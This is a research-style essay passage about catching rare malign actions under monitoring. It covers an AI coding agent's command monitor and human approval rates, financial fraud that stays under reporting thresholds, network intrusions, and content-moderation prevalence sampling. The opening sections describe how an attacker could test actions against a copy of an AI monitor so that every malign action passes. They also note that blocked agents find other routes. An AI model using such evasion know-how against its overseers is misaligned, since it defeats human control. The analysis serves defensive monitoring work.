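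Approving an agent's commands one by one is more like baggage screening. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic monitor caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own code, but in ordinary use developers approve 97% of permission requests.

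### How to raise precision

The strongest reply to Axelsson's argument is that an organisation can check the alerts automatically too. In the running example, a second check would start from a base rate of 1.75% instead of 0.002%, so it could have a much higher error rate and still be useful. Anthropic's second check cleared about 95% of the first one's false flags and kept about 89% of its true ones. If a second check did as well here, it would reduce the 1,028 alerts to 16 true and 48 false, a precision of 25%.

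That is probably optimistic. Anthropic deliberately made its first check overcautious, so many of its false flags may have been easy to clear. When a more selective monitor wrongly flags a harmless action, a second monitor is more likely to flag it too, especially if both use similar models and read the same record.

Combining different sources of evidence can help more. Roelofs (2024) reports on a model that combined weak signals from many alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model found all 592 attacks in the evaluation, with 2 false positives. This shows that precision far above Axelsson's target is possible in a real company, although such an evaluation includes only attacks that somebody has identified.

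Better rules and more context also help. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules cause much more work if they don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and that better rule design could reduce a security centre's workload without losing coverage. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's monitor with synthetic attacks, Anthropic's main change was to give the monitor more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The monitor's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

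Cheap, capable AI models can also read thousands of alerts a day, which removes much of the limit that Axelsson's lone security officer imposed. In Anthropic's study, the monitor's performance did not decline over long sessions. A false alert is also less disruptive when no person has to deal with it. When Anthropic's monitor wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, and the system turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

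Further checks on the alerts can't catch a malign action that the first monitor never flagged. In the running example, the monitor misses two of the 20 malign actions each day, as long as the attacker doesn't adapt. An attacker who can test actions against a copy of the monitor could use only those that pass, and then all 20 would go through without an alert.

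## How do fraudsters use transactions that are barely checked?

Fraudsters can look up many of the amounts below which a transaction gets little scrutiny, because these are public in laws and payment rules. They therefore often don't need a copy of a bank's monitoring software to test against, and they seldom have one. They can keep each transaction under such an amount or use a type of payment or parcel that the rules exempt. They may also come across a type that nobody monitors.

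### Staying under a threshold

American banks must report every cash deposit or withdrawal above $10,000 to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. Someone with $50,000 to hide could split it into six deposits of a little over $8,000. US law makes this a crime, called structuring, even if the person earned the money legally.

Banks also have to look for deposits that have been split to avoid reporting. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), which settled a case against TD Bank, explains that a bank must add multiple cash transactions together and report them if they total more than $10,000. It must also file a suspicious activity report on transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that someone designed them to evade the reporting rules. Splitting a deposit to avoid the routine report therefore risks a suspicious activity report, which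 is more damaging.

Launderers can make the pattern harder to see by spreading transactions across different places. In 2014, FinCEN warned banks about "funnel accounts", which receive several cash deposits in one area, often each below the reporting threshold, before somebody withdraws the money in a different area soon afterwards. A clerk at any one branch sees only a modest deposit.

Fraudsters can exploit thresholds that no law sets, since most people will not spend an hour on the phone over a $7 charge. In *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, asked a court to stop a scheme that had charged more than 1.3 million credit and debit cards since at least 2006. The charges ranged from 20 cents to $10 and totaled about $10 million, and most cards received only one. The scheme billed through more than 100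 fake companies. The FTC argued that the people behind it kept the charges small to avoid notice by cardholders and the card companies' fraud detection. The FTC had received just over 1,000 complaints, about one for every 1,300 cards.

Other cardholders noticed the charges without telling the FTC. Computerwoche's *FTC says scammers stole millions using virtual companies* reports the agency's figures: 1.35 million cards were charged a total of $9.5 million, an average of $7 a card. Cardholders noticed 78,724 of the charges, and about 94% went uncontested.

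A 6% chance of notice is far higher than most of the sampling rates discussed earlier. At that rate, it would take about 17 charges, on average, for a victim to notice one. Yet the scheme ran for about four years, probably because nobody put the 78,724 cases together. A bank that refunds one customer $7 has little reason to suspect a $9.5 million fraud, and the cases were scattered among many card issuers and more than 100 company names, so each fake company had fewer than 800 on average.

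These are the FTC's allegations, and the FTC notes that a complaint is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The court froze the defendants' assets pending a trial.

### Exempt payments

European law requires *strong customer authentication* for most electronic payments, which means customers prove who they are in two independent ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. To keep small purchases quick, the rules let payment companies skip this step for some payments. In 2024, these could include contactless payments of up to €50 in a shop and remote payments, such as online purchases, of up to €30. A company that skips the step is liable if the payment was unauthorised.

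The newest figures come from the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EU's banking regulator and its central bank. In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) had twice the fraud rate without strong authentication that they had with it. The rates for particular exemptions differ widely:

| Card payments in 2024 | Fraud as a share of value |
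|---|---|
| All card payments | 0.033% |
| Small contactless payments in person, exempt | 0.00% |
| Small remote payments, exempt | 0.10–0.11% |
| Remote payments, exempt after the provider judged them low-risk | 0.08–0.09% |
| Remote payments that the merchant starts under an earlier agreement, outside the requirement | 0.12–0.15% |

Per euro spent, fraud losses were about three times as high for small remote payments without authentication as for card payments in general. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting transactions that could fall under common exemptions. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), an account of their report, describes repeated small card payments meant to avoid detection or exploit the exemptions.

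The threefold difference exaggerates the effect of the exemption, though. The average for all cards includes purchases in shops, which make up most card payments and have much less fraud. A fair comparison would be between small remote payments with and without authentication, but the published figures don't allow that.

Comparing fraud rates between authenticated and exempt payments can be misleading. Bank transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than exempt ones, but the EBA and ECB point out that companies apply it to larger and riskier transfers. Many of the exempt transfers are between a customer's own accounts.

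Contactless payments are also small and exempt, and far more numerous, yet they attract almost no fraud (0.00% in the table). A thief in a shop needs the physical card or phone and has to steal another to continue, while someone with a list of card numbers can try thousands of them from a desk. The danger of an exemption seems to depend less on the size of each payment than on how easily a fraudster can repeat it.

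Fraud has also moved to payments where strong authentication doesn't apply or doesn't help. Card fraud rates were about 17 times higher than for domestic payments when the other party's payment company was outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require authentication. With bank transfers, fraudsters increasingly deceive account owners into making the payment and completing the authentication themselves. This kind of deception accounted for 65% of the value of transfer fraud in 2023 and 74% in 2024.

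### Exempt parcels

Until 2025 the United States let each person import goods worth up to $800 a day free of duty and tax. According to Reuters, 134 million parcels entered this way in the 2015 fiscal year and about 1.37 billion in 2024. A US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) official said in late 2024 that the agency could not handle such growth, according to International Trade Today's *CBP's Pullam* (2024).

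Online shops used the exemption, and so did smugglers. In the fiscal year up to 30 July 2024, exempt parcels accounted for 89% of all cargo seizures, 97% of drug seizures in cargo and 72% of seizures for health and safety reasons, according to a CBP release on Publicnow (2024).

Exempt parcels vastly outnumbered other shipments, so they could account for 89% of seizures without being any more likely than other cargo to contain something illegal. The percentages also count seizures rather than quantities, so an envelope of pills counts as much as a container of them. They leave out drugs that customs officers find in cars or on travellers.

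A better measure is the share of parcels that break the rules. International Trade Today's *JFK Port Official* (2024) gives 2% for parcels from express carriers and 12% for another type of entry, for which importers had to supply a detailed product code. Even 2% of a billion parcels is 20 million. The 12% rate may be higher partly because the product codes helped officers to spot violations. If officers opened parcels that looked suspicious instead of a random selection, both rates overstate how common violations are among all parcels.

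The government ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong on 2 May 2025 and for the rest of the world on 29 August. CBP said in an announcement carried by Air Freight News that its seizures of unsafe and non-compliant low-value goods had risen by 82% since 2 May. According to Supply Chain Dive, cheap goods now enter by routes that require more detailed information about the contents.

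That is encouraging, but seizures could also have risen because officers opened more parcels or smugglers sent more, not only because officers recognised more of the illegal parcels they saw. CBP credits its better data, which is plausible, since smuggling is unlikely to have nearly doubled just as the rules became stricter. The figure still doesn't show what share of illegal parcels gets through, or how much smuggling moved to other routes.

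### A category that nobody monitors

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, left most of its transactions unmonitored without a recorded analysis of the risk. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank's automatic monitoring left out 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to money laundering conspiracy and other charges.

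The biggest gaps were in everyday banking. FinCEN found that the system could not monitor 98% of domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the network that American banks use for salaries and bills. It also missed nearly all cheques. Staff proposed a rule for domestic transfers in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. When a regulator later found the gap, the bank replied that it had historically rated these payments as low-risk, but could not find any document to support this. Some of its internal assessments listed Automated Clearing House transfers as monitored because the system covered the small share that were international.

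The gaps lasted partly because executives wanted to keep the budget flat from year to year. In 2018 the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and new rules would have added to it. When managers reviewed the monitoring of high-risk countries, they approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alarms. Staff could take countries off the high-risk list but not add any. The bank thus avoided broader monitoring because of alert overload, which also leads security teams to narrow their detection rules.

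FinCEN ties several cases to the gaps. Between 2018 and 2023, the bank processed more than 3,000 transactions, worth over $300 million, for a Ponzi scheme that posed as a property company. Nearly half of these were cheques or cheque deposits, worth over $40 million, which the bank did not properly monitor. In another case, a supposed heating and air-conditioning company told the bank it earned at most $500,000 a year. Over nine months, more than $3.5 million moved through its accounts, partly in over 1,000 payments through peer-to-peer payment apps. The activity showed signs of human trafficking, and the bank reported it only after law enforcement asked.

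Even where a rule existed, its threshold could make it almost useless. From 2020, TD Bank monitored Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, with rules written for wire transfers. One rule raised an alert when an account received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. But a Zelle customer at the bank could send only $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the rule only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. Most misuse would have stayed under the threshold without any effort by the people responsible.

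The case is weaker evidence that criminals sought out the unmonitored categories. Prosecutors say that the bank's failures enabled three laundering networks to move more than $670 million through its accounts, but this money was not necessarily part of the $18.3 trillion. At least two of the networks got round checks that did exist. The largest moved over $470 million through large cash deposits, many of them well above $10,000. It gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, and employees left the name of the person making the deposits out of the required reports. Five employees helped another network. FinCEN cites investigators at the bank who knew that "bad actors" targeted it, partly because its policies differed from those of other banks, but nothing in the case shows that outsiders knew which categories its software left out.

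### Counters, linked accounts and random checks

The European exemptions limit repeated small payments by number or total value. For contactless payments, the company has to ask for strong authentication again after five payments in a row or once the payments since the last check pass €150, depending on which limit it uses. For small remote payments, the limits are five payments or €100. A thief who picks up a card just after its owner has entered the PIN can therefore spend at most €250 in contactless payments under the five-payment limit, or €150 under the value limit.

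The very low fraud rate for contactless payments is consistent with counters reducing fraud. But small remote payments also have a counter, and their fraud rate is above 0.1%. All payments under these two exemptions are subject to such a limit, so the European figures include no group without one for comparison.

A counter also protects only the thing it counts. These counters limit the loss on each card, but the scheme in the FTC case charged most cards only once, so no per-card counter would have detected it. A count of disputed charges for each merchant would have been more likely to detect it, and a combined count for all 100 or so companies would have been more likely still, if somebody had known that the companies were connected.

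The American cash rule depends on linking accounts, since a bank can add up a person's deposits only if it knows who made them. The law therefore requires banks to verify and record the name of whoever brings in the cash. The largest laundering network at TD Bank evaded the rule by using accounts in other people's names and staff who did not record the depositor.

The time and place of transactions can link accounts held under different names. In late 2023 an outside company working for TD Bank analysed cash withdrawals in Colombia and found several cards being used at the same machine, seconds or minutes apart. It estimated that about 20,000 accounts were involved. Any one of the withdrawals could have been a tourist's. The bank had already begun to search for such accounts by hand, two years after its staff first raised concerns, and the search led to suspicious activity reports and account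 closures. FinCEN says the bank never properly tested this method, so nobody knows what share of the accounts it finds.

Defenders can also check some small transactions at random. The European exemptions are optional, so a company may require strong authentication for any small payment. If card companies had asked cardholders to confirm a random 1% of small charges while the FTC's alleged fraudsters were at work, they would have asked about roughly 13,500 of the 1.35 million fraudulent charges. That is fewer than the 78,724 that cardholders noticed anyway, so random checks would have helped only if someone had pooled the answers.

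The main advantage of random checks over waiting for complaints is that they would also cover people who never read their statements. They would also help estimate how much fraud there is among all small charges, much as random tax audits do for unpaid tax. But none of these payment or parcel cases includes a trial of random checks, and it is doubtful that they would deter fraudsters who can discard a fake company and start another.

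### Fraud missing from the figures

Published fraud rates include only the fraud that somebody recognised and reported. This matters more for small payments, because people are more likely to overlook a missing €7 than a missing €2,000. If European cardholders overlooked small fraudulent charges as often as the Americans in the FTC case did, the true fraud rate for small remote payments would be about 17 times the reported one, or nearly 2%. That estimate is probably much too high, since many people now get a message on their phone for every payment. But official figures almost certainly make small payments look safer, relative to large ones, than they are.

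Reporting rules can also hide fraud. European customers can get a direct debit refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason, and companies don't have to investigate whether fraud was involved. Many countries report no figures for losses from direct debit fraud. The EBA and ECB name this refund right and the limited use of direct debits in some countries as possible causes.

How many suspicious transactions a bank reports depends on where it looks. TD Bank began reporting a Ponzi scheme's transactions only after an inquiry from law enforcement in 2021, and at first it reported about 1% of them. In 2024 it filed a report covering about 98%, though the transactions had been in its records all along. As part of its settlement, the bank agreed to hire an independent consultant to search its old transactions for activity it should have reported, according to JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3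 Billion Penalty from FinCEN*. Such a search can show how much the bank missed by not monitoring those transactions, except for laundering that looks like ordinary business even to someone looking for it.

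## How do intruders stay inside normal network activity?

Network intruders can also make their activity look like ordinary business by logging in with a real employee's password, using the administrative tools already on the machines, and working slowly. Both main kinds of intrusion detection have trouble finding intruders who do this.

### Known signatures and departures from normal

Signature detection compares activity with patterns from known attacks, such as a string of bytes from a particular virus. Anomaly detection builds a model of normal activity and raises an alert when activity departs from it. Brauckhoff explains in *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection and Evaluation* (2010) that signatures find known attacks fairly reliably and with few false alarms, but can't find new ones. Anomaly detection can find new attacks, but it relies on the assumption that unusual activity is often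 malicious. Where that assumption is wrong, staff get more false alarms than they can handle.

An intruder who uses a stolen password and ordinary tools leaves almost nothing for a detection signature to match. Security agencies call this "living off the land". If a company flagged every use of these tools, most of the alerts would come from its own administrators, who use them every day.

Anomaly detection is more likely to catch an intruder, but only if the intruder does something unusual enough. Suppose an employee opens 40 to 80 files a day, and the company's system raises an alert above 100. An intruder using the same account can copy 20 more files every day without raising an alert, which adds up to 10,000 files in 500 days.

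The company could lower the threshold. If it has 5,000 employees and each exceeds the new threshold on one day in a hundred, honest staff will cause 50 alerts a day. Brauckhoff reports that resolving a network alarm typically took about an hour, so 50 alerts would occupy about six people full-time. A method in the same thesis cut the time per alarm to a few minutes by automatically picking out the traffic behind it. With that method, the company could handle the alerts from a lower threshold, but an intruder could respond by copying fewer files a day.

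If an intruder is already inside the network when the detection system learns what is normal, the system may classify the intrusion as normal activity.

### What sampling does to network data

Internet providers carry too much traffic to store it all, and some keep at most one in every 1,000 packets, the small units of data sent over a network. A *flow* is a series of packets between the same two programs on two machines, such as the packets that deliver one web page.

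Mai, Chuah and colleagues (2006), in *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?*, measured how much sampling harms detection. They took traffic recordings from a large provider's main links and sampled them in four ways. Random packet sampling picks individual packets, while random flow sampling picks whole flows. Smart sampling is more likely to pick larger flows and keeps every flow above a set size. Sample-and-hold picks packets at random and then keeps all later packets of the same flow. The last two are meant for measuring the largest flows. To compare the methods, the researchers adjusted them to keep about the same number of flows.

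Their first test used 17 hours of traffic from April 2003 that included known denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. In the full data, a detector found 21 sudden changes in the number of new flows. It found far fewer in most of the samples:

| Packet sampling rate | Share of flows kept by each method | Random packets | Random flows | Smart sampling | Sample-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
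| 1 in 10 | 36.7% | 19 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.0% | 6 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1 | 13 | 1 | 1 |

Most of these surges consisted of many small flows, which smart sampling and sample-and-hold tend to skip. On another of the provider's links, smart sampling at the middle setting kept flows containing 63% of all packets. An audit that favours large items can therefore cover most of the volume and still miss nearly every attack made of small ones.

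Random flow sampling did best, partly because it had more data. It keeps every packet of the flows it picks, so at the middle setting it had about eight times as much data as random packet sampling. With similar amounts of data, the two methods performed about equally well at high rates, where sampling 10% of packets revealed 19 surges and sampling 8% of flows revealed 18. At low rates, flow sampling still seems better, since 1.5% of flows revealed 13 surges and 1% of packets revealed 6. Flow sampling also requires the router to assign every packet to a flow before sampling, which Mai and colleagues considered too demanding for wide use.

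Even random flow sampling missed 8 of the 21 surges at the lowest rate, because sampling adds noise. Suppose an average of λ new flows arrive per second, with variance σ², and a router keeps each with probability p. The variance of the sampled count is then approximately:

p²σ² + λp(1 − p)

The first term is the original variation, scaled down, and the second is noise from choosing flows at random. As p gets smaller, the first term shrinks faster than the second. At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, noise made up almost 80% of the variance, so a real surge stood out much less.

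The second test covered port scans, in which someone tries many addresses or entry points on a machine to find a way in. One detector flagged sources whose connections often failed. Because the recordings showed traffic in only one direction, it counted a connection as failed if the data showed only a single opening packet. With the full data, it found 79.6% of the known scanners. With one packet in ten, it found about 81%, but false alarms roughly tripled because sampling had reduced many long, harmless connections to a single packet, so they looked like failed ones. With one packet in 500, it found only 45.6% of scanners.

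A second detector in the study counted the different addresses or entry points each source contacted. With packet sampling, it raised about a tenth as many false alarms as the first, since cutting a connection short doesn't change which address it went to.

The results probably overstate how badly a well-designed system would do, since the researchers deliberately left the first scan detector on settings meant for unsampled traffic. They also didn't investigate what caused the 21 surges, so some may have been harmless. But surges and scans involve thousands of flows, while an intruder might make only 50 connections in total. A 1.5% sample of flows would have a 53% chance of including at least one of those connections, and it would probably look like any other login.

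### Why measures of spread survive sampling

In the same year, Brauckhoff, Tellenbach and colleagues published *Impact of Packet Sampling on Anomaly Detection Metrics*. They reconstructed packets from complete flow records of the outbreak of Blaster, a worm that spread between Windows computers in August 2003. They then simulated sampling at progressively lower rates and compared the results with a baseline that left out the worm's traffic. This let them measure how visible the worm was without relying on a particular detector.

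Sampling hardly affected the worm's apparent size in packets or bytes, but it badly distorted the flow count. Even under heavy sampling, the worm remained visible in measures of *entropy*, which describe how evenly traffic is spread. Entropy is low if a few addresses account for most of the traffic and high if many addresses have similar shares.

As a simplified example, suppose a network normally carries 1,000 flows of 100 packets each, and one infected machine then sends 10,000 single-packet probes, raising the number of flows to 11,000. If a router samples one packet in 100, each normal flow has a 63% chance of appearing in the sample, but each probe has only a 1% chance. The sample contains about 634 normal flows and 100 probes, so the number of sampled flows rises by only 16% while the actual number rises elevenfold.

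The number of packets rises by 10% with or without sampling, but a busy network can easily vary that much normally. The infected machine sends about 9% of all packets in both the full data and the sample. If no other machine normally sends more than 1%, that share is a clear warning. Entropy reflects such changes in how traffic is distributed.

Later work supports this result, at least for worms. In *Detection, classification and visualization of anomalies using generalized entropy metrics*, Tellenbach analysed traffic from the Blaster and Witty worms and found that entropy was robust to packet sampling. With some mixes of traffic, sampling even made the worm easier to locate. But Tellenbach also says that entropy-based methods need improvement for small and medium-sized anomalies. A careful intruder would cause an even smaller anomaly, and might not change the distribution at all.

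Signature detection works much less well on sampled traffic. *Characterizing and Improving Distributed Intrusion Detection Systems* tested Snort, a widely used, mainly signature-based program, and found that its performance dropped considerably even when it received one packet in five. If a signature depends on two particular packets, a sample of one in five includes both only 4% of the time.

### Why learned detectors disappoint outside the laboratory

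By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but few organisations used them. Sommer and Paxson (2010) argue in *Outside the Closed World* that one reason is that machine learning is better at recognising things like its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from normal traffic. It has to treat everything else as suspicious, which works only if its examples cover nearly everything normal.

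Network traffic makes this especially hard because, even within one network, the amount of data and the length of connections can change greatly from hour to hour. Averaging over longer periods makes traffic look steadier but also hides small attacks.

Mistakes also matter more in intrusion detection than in an online shop's book recommendations. A wrong recommendation does little harm, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and Axelsson had already shown how numerous false alarms can be when attacks are rare. The analyst also needs to know what an alert means. A detector may report that a machine is sending an unusual amount of data without showing whether the cause is theft or a new backup system. The answer can depend on local rules, since a university may allow file sharing that a bank forbids.

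Sommer and Paxson's last complaint was that researchers had little realistic data for testing. In 2003, Mahoney and Chan had found that one packet header field in a widely used set of simulated traffic took certain values only during attacks. A detector could score well by learning to recognize those values, which were an artifact of the simulation.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow kind of attack, understand why a detector works, and test it on real traffic. They did not conclude that machine learning was useless here.

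Later research supports both the criticism and the advice. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common mistakes, such as testing only in a laboratory or ignoring the base rate. They found at least three of these mistakes in every paper.

*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a narrow detector that looks for an intruder moving from machine to machine inside a company. One warning sign is a chain of logins in which someone switches to another person's account and reaches a machine that the first account could not access. On 15 months of real data with more than 780 million logins, Hopper detected 94.5% of over 300 attack scenarios and raised fewer than nine false alarms a day. That is less than one false alarm per 190,000 logins, better than Axelsson's target of one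 in 100,000.

This is the best answer to the pessimists, although the researchers simulated nearly all the attacks. Hopper also can't detect an intruder whose first stolen account already has access to everything they want.

Sommer and Paxson's argument should apply at least partly to AI agents. An agent's normal behaviour can change abruptly when a company installs a new model, and a detector trained on the old model's work may then flag much of what the new one does. Hopper suggests looking for something more specific, such as an agent using credentials that its task doesn't require.

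### SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon

In 2020 intruders got into many organisations through Orion, a trusted program that organisations use to manage their networks. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had entered the network of Orion's American maker, SolarWinds, by September 2019. From March 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers Orion updates that contained a back door. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the intruders then broke into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

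Nobody exposed the operation until December 2020. Staff at the security company FireEye noticed that someone had registered a second phone to approve logins for an employee's account. The employee said the phone wasn't theirs, and the investigation that followed led to Orion.

More random sampling of customers' software would not have helped much. All roughly 18,000 copies contained the back door, so checking any one of them would have been enough if the reviewer had recognised it. But the updates came from the real supplier with a valid digital signature, and the back door's traffic resembled Orion's own. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed unusual traffic from one of its Orion servers in May 2020. Investigators looked into it but didn't realise it was part of a much wider attack.

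Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States and its allies link to the Chinese government. Microsoft and several governments made the group's campaign public in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies and their partners warned that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis.

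The group mostly used valid accounts and tools already on the victims' systems. It also did little that would draw attention, since keeping access for later requires much less activity than stealing large amounts of data. A small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned it was a victim when the FBI called in November 2023. The security company Dragos later found that the hackers had been inside the utility's network for more than 300 days.

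Both discoveries depended on information that checking a single event would not provide. FireEye's staff could ask the employee about the phone, and the FBI knew about other victims. An organisation can make such discoveries more likely by asking people to confirm changes to their accounts, sharing information with others, and keeping logs long enough to search later.

### How long intruders stay, and who finds them

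Mandiant, a security company now owned by Google, publishes yearly figures on the break-ins it investigates. Its main measure is *dwell time*, the number of days between the start of an intrusion and its discovery. The median was 416 days in 2011, 24 days in 2020 and 11 days in 2024.

In 57% of the 2024 cases, the victim first heard about the break-in from someone outside the organisation. The median time to discovery was 10 days when the victim's own staff found the break-in, 26 days when an outsider such as the police or another company reported it, and 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand.

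Ransom attacks also explain part of the long-term fall in median dwell time. Attackers who lock up a company's files and demand money have to reveal themselves to get paid. Their share of Mandiant's cases rose from 14% in 2019 to 25% in 2020. In 2020 the median dwell time was 5 days for these cases and 45 days for all others. More ransom attacks therefore lower the overall median even if companies get no better at finding spies. Detection has probably improved too, since 45 days is far below 416, but the figures don't show how much better companies have become at finding intruders who want to stay hidden.

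A larger problem is that these figures, like published fraud rates, include only the cases that somebody discovered. Suppose 100 intrusions begin in a year, victims discover 60 of them after about ten days, and nobody ever discovers the other 40. The published median would be about ten days, and it would be the same if 4,000 had gone undiscovered. Better detection can temporarily raise the median. If a new search method also uncovers 70 old intrusions that have each lasted three years, the median for that year's 130 discoveries rises from ten days to three years.

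Long intrusions also leave poorer records. In September 2025 Google described a campaign by suspected Chinese hackers who had stayed in victims' networks for an average of 393 days. They had often been there longer than the victims kept their logs, so investigators could not always tell how they had got in.

Records of discovered intrusions prove that an intruder can stay hidden for at least five years, and they show which kinds of evidence have exposed intruders. They can't show what share of intruders escape detection. To estimate that share, someone has to stage intrusions and count how many the defenders find.

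The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs "red teams", which break into organisations' networks with their permission. In 2022 one team entered the network of a large critical infrastructure organisation whose security CISA considered mature. The team moved between several sites and gained access to important systems. It then deliberately took noisier actions to test the defenders' response, and they still did not detect it. One exercise can't establish a general detection rate, but if a real attacker had carried out this intrusion and stayed quiet, Mandiant's figures would never have included it.

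## How do platforms measure and miss rare violations among billions of posts?

Social media companies can estimate how much harmful content their moderation misses by manually checking a random sample of what users saw, without staging any attacks. Facebook (2021), now Meta, explained why it preferred this method to its "proactive rate", the share of removed posts that its software found before any user reported them. That rate had passed 97% for hate speech but, like published fraud rates, it covers only detected cases.

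### How companies measure prevalence

Meta's method page, *Prevalence*, describes how the company measures violations on Facebook and Instagram. Meta counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen. Its staff sample views, read each post in full and mark it as violating or harmless. Sometimes two reviewers label a post and a third settles disagreements. In the simplest case, they then divide the number of violating views by the size of the sample.

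In the second quarter of 2026, 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook were of content that broke the platform's rules on violent or graphic material, and 0.07–0.08% were of content that broke its rules on nudity or sexual activity, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

YouTube calls its version the violative view rate, and Google's *Transparency Report* explains that it leaves out spam. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, an assessment that Google paid for, describes samples of about 4,000 views a day. YouTube tilts them towards videos that a classifier scores as risky, then corrects for the tilt. In the first quarter of 2021 the rate was 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. (Barnett's conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, which contradicts the assessment's own table.)

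A single day's sample is much less precise. For a hypothetical population where 0.2% of views broke the rules, Barnett calculated a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, so one day's estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.1% and 0.3%. Averaging 91 days reduces the margin of error to about 0.01 percentage points.

Both companies count views because a post that a million people see usually does more harm than one that nobody sees. Suppose a small platform has 1,000 posts with 100,000 views in total. If one violating post gets 5,000 views, violations make up 5% of views but only 0.1% of posts, so counting posts would hide its reach. If instead 50 violating posts get two views each, counting views would put violations at 0.1%, even though they make up 5% of posts.

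Meta acknowledges that its metric assumes harm is proportional to views. That seems reasonable for nudity, but much less so for a death threat that only its target reads or bomb-making instructions that reach twenty people, both of which would barely affect the metric.

### Why the rarest categories get only an upper limit

Suppose 2 in every 10,000 views show some kind of violation. A random sample of 10,000 views will contain two violations on average, but about 14% of samples will contain none. If reviewers find exactly two, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 per 10,000, a thirtyfold range. To estimate the rate to within about 10%, they would need a sample of about two million views, which would contain roughly 400 violations. Malign actions in the running example are ten times rarer than these violations.

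For categories like this, Meta gives only an upper limit. Its method page gives the example of a 0.04% limit for terrorist propaganda. By the rule of three, a simple random sample of 7,500 views with no propaganda would support that limit. If people saw 100 billion posts a day (an invented figure), the limit would allow 40 million views of propaganda a day. The true number could fall from 10 million to 10,000 without changing the published limit. So the measurement is least informative about some of the categories where a single post can matter most.

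These intervals account only for random sampling error, and labelling errors can be larger. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless post in 1,000 as violating, a sample of 10,000 views would contain about ten false violations alongside the two real ones. Meta's second and third reviewers help catch such mistakes. But in late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

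Meta also said it would start using AI tools to measure prevalence. It credits large language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. If similar models both remove posts and label the sample, any violation they all fail to recognise will stay online and be left out of the statistics. A company could check for this by having people independently label part of the sample.

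### Prominent accounts

In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, examined how the company treated politicians, celebrities and business partners. When Meta's systems flagged an ordinary user's post, the company usually removed it at once. Under the cross-check programme, flagged posts from listed accounts stayed up until further reviewers had checked them. The board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* describes up to five reviews before removal, with the process ending if any reviewer found the post acceptable.

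A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that most views happen when a post is fresh, so a late removal prevents little of the harm. The footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and people viewed them 56 million times before Meta removed them, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog.

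With 100 billion views a day, those 56 million views would have added about 0.0006 percentage points to that quarter's prevalence, far too little to notice in a range such as 0.20–0.21%.

Cross-check addresses the real problem of mistaken enforcement. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, and at 99% accuracy a million would be mistakes. Depending on the period, reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of the flagged posts from listed accounts. But Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, so nobody could tell how many of those posts the reviewers had cleared wrongly.

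Meta also had a list of "technical corrections", which fully exempted particular accounts from particular rules and blocked enforcement about a thousand times a day. Different teams could add exemptions for the same account without coordinating, and Meta admitted that some accounts were largely protected by accident. Exclusions in security software accumulate similarly. The Oversight Board later reported that Meta had cut the exemption list by more than half and cleared the cross-check backlogs.

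### Languages with few moderators

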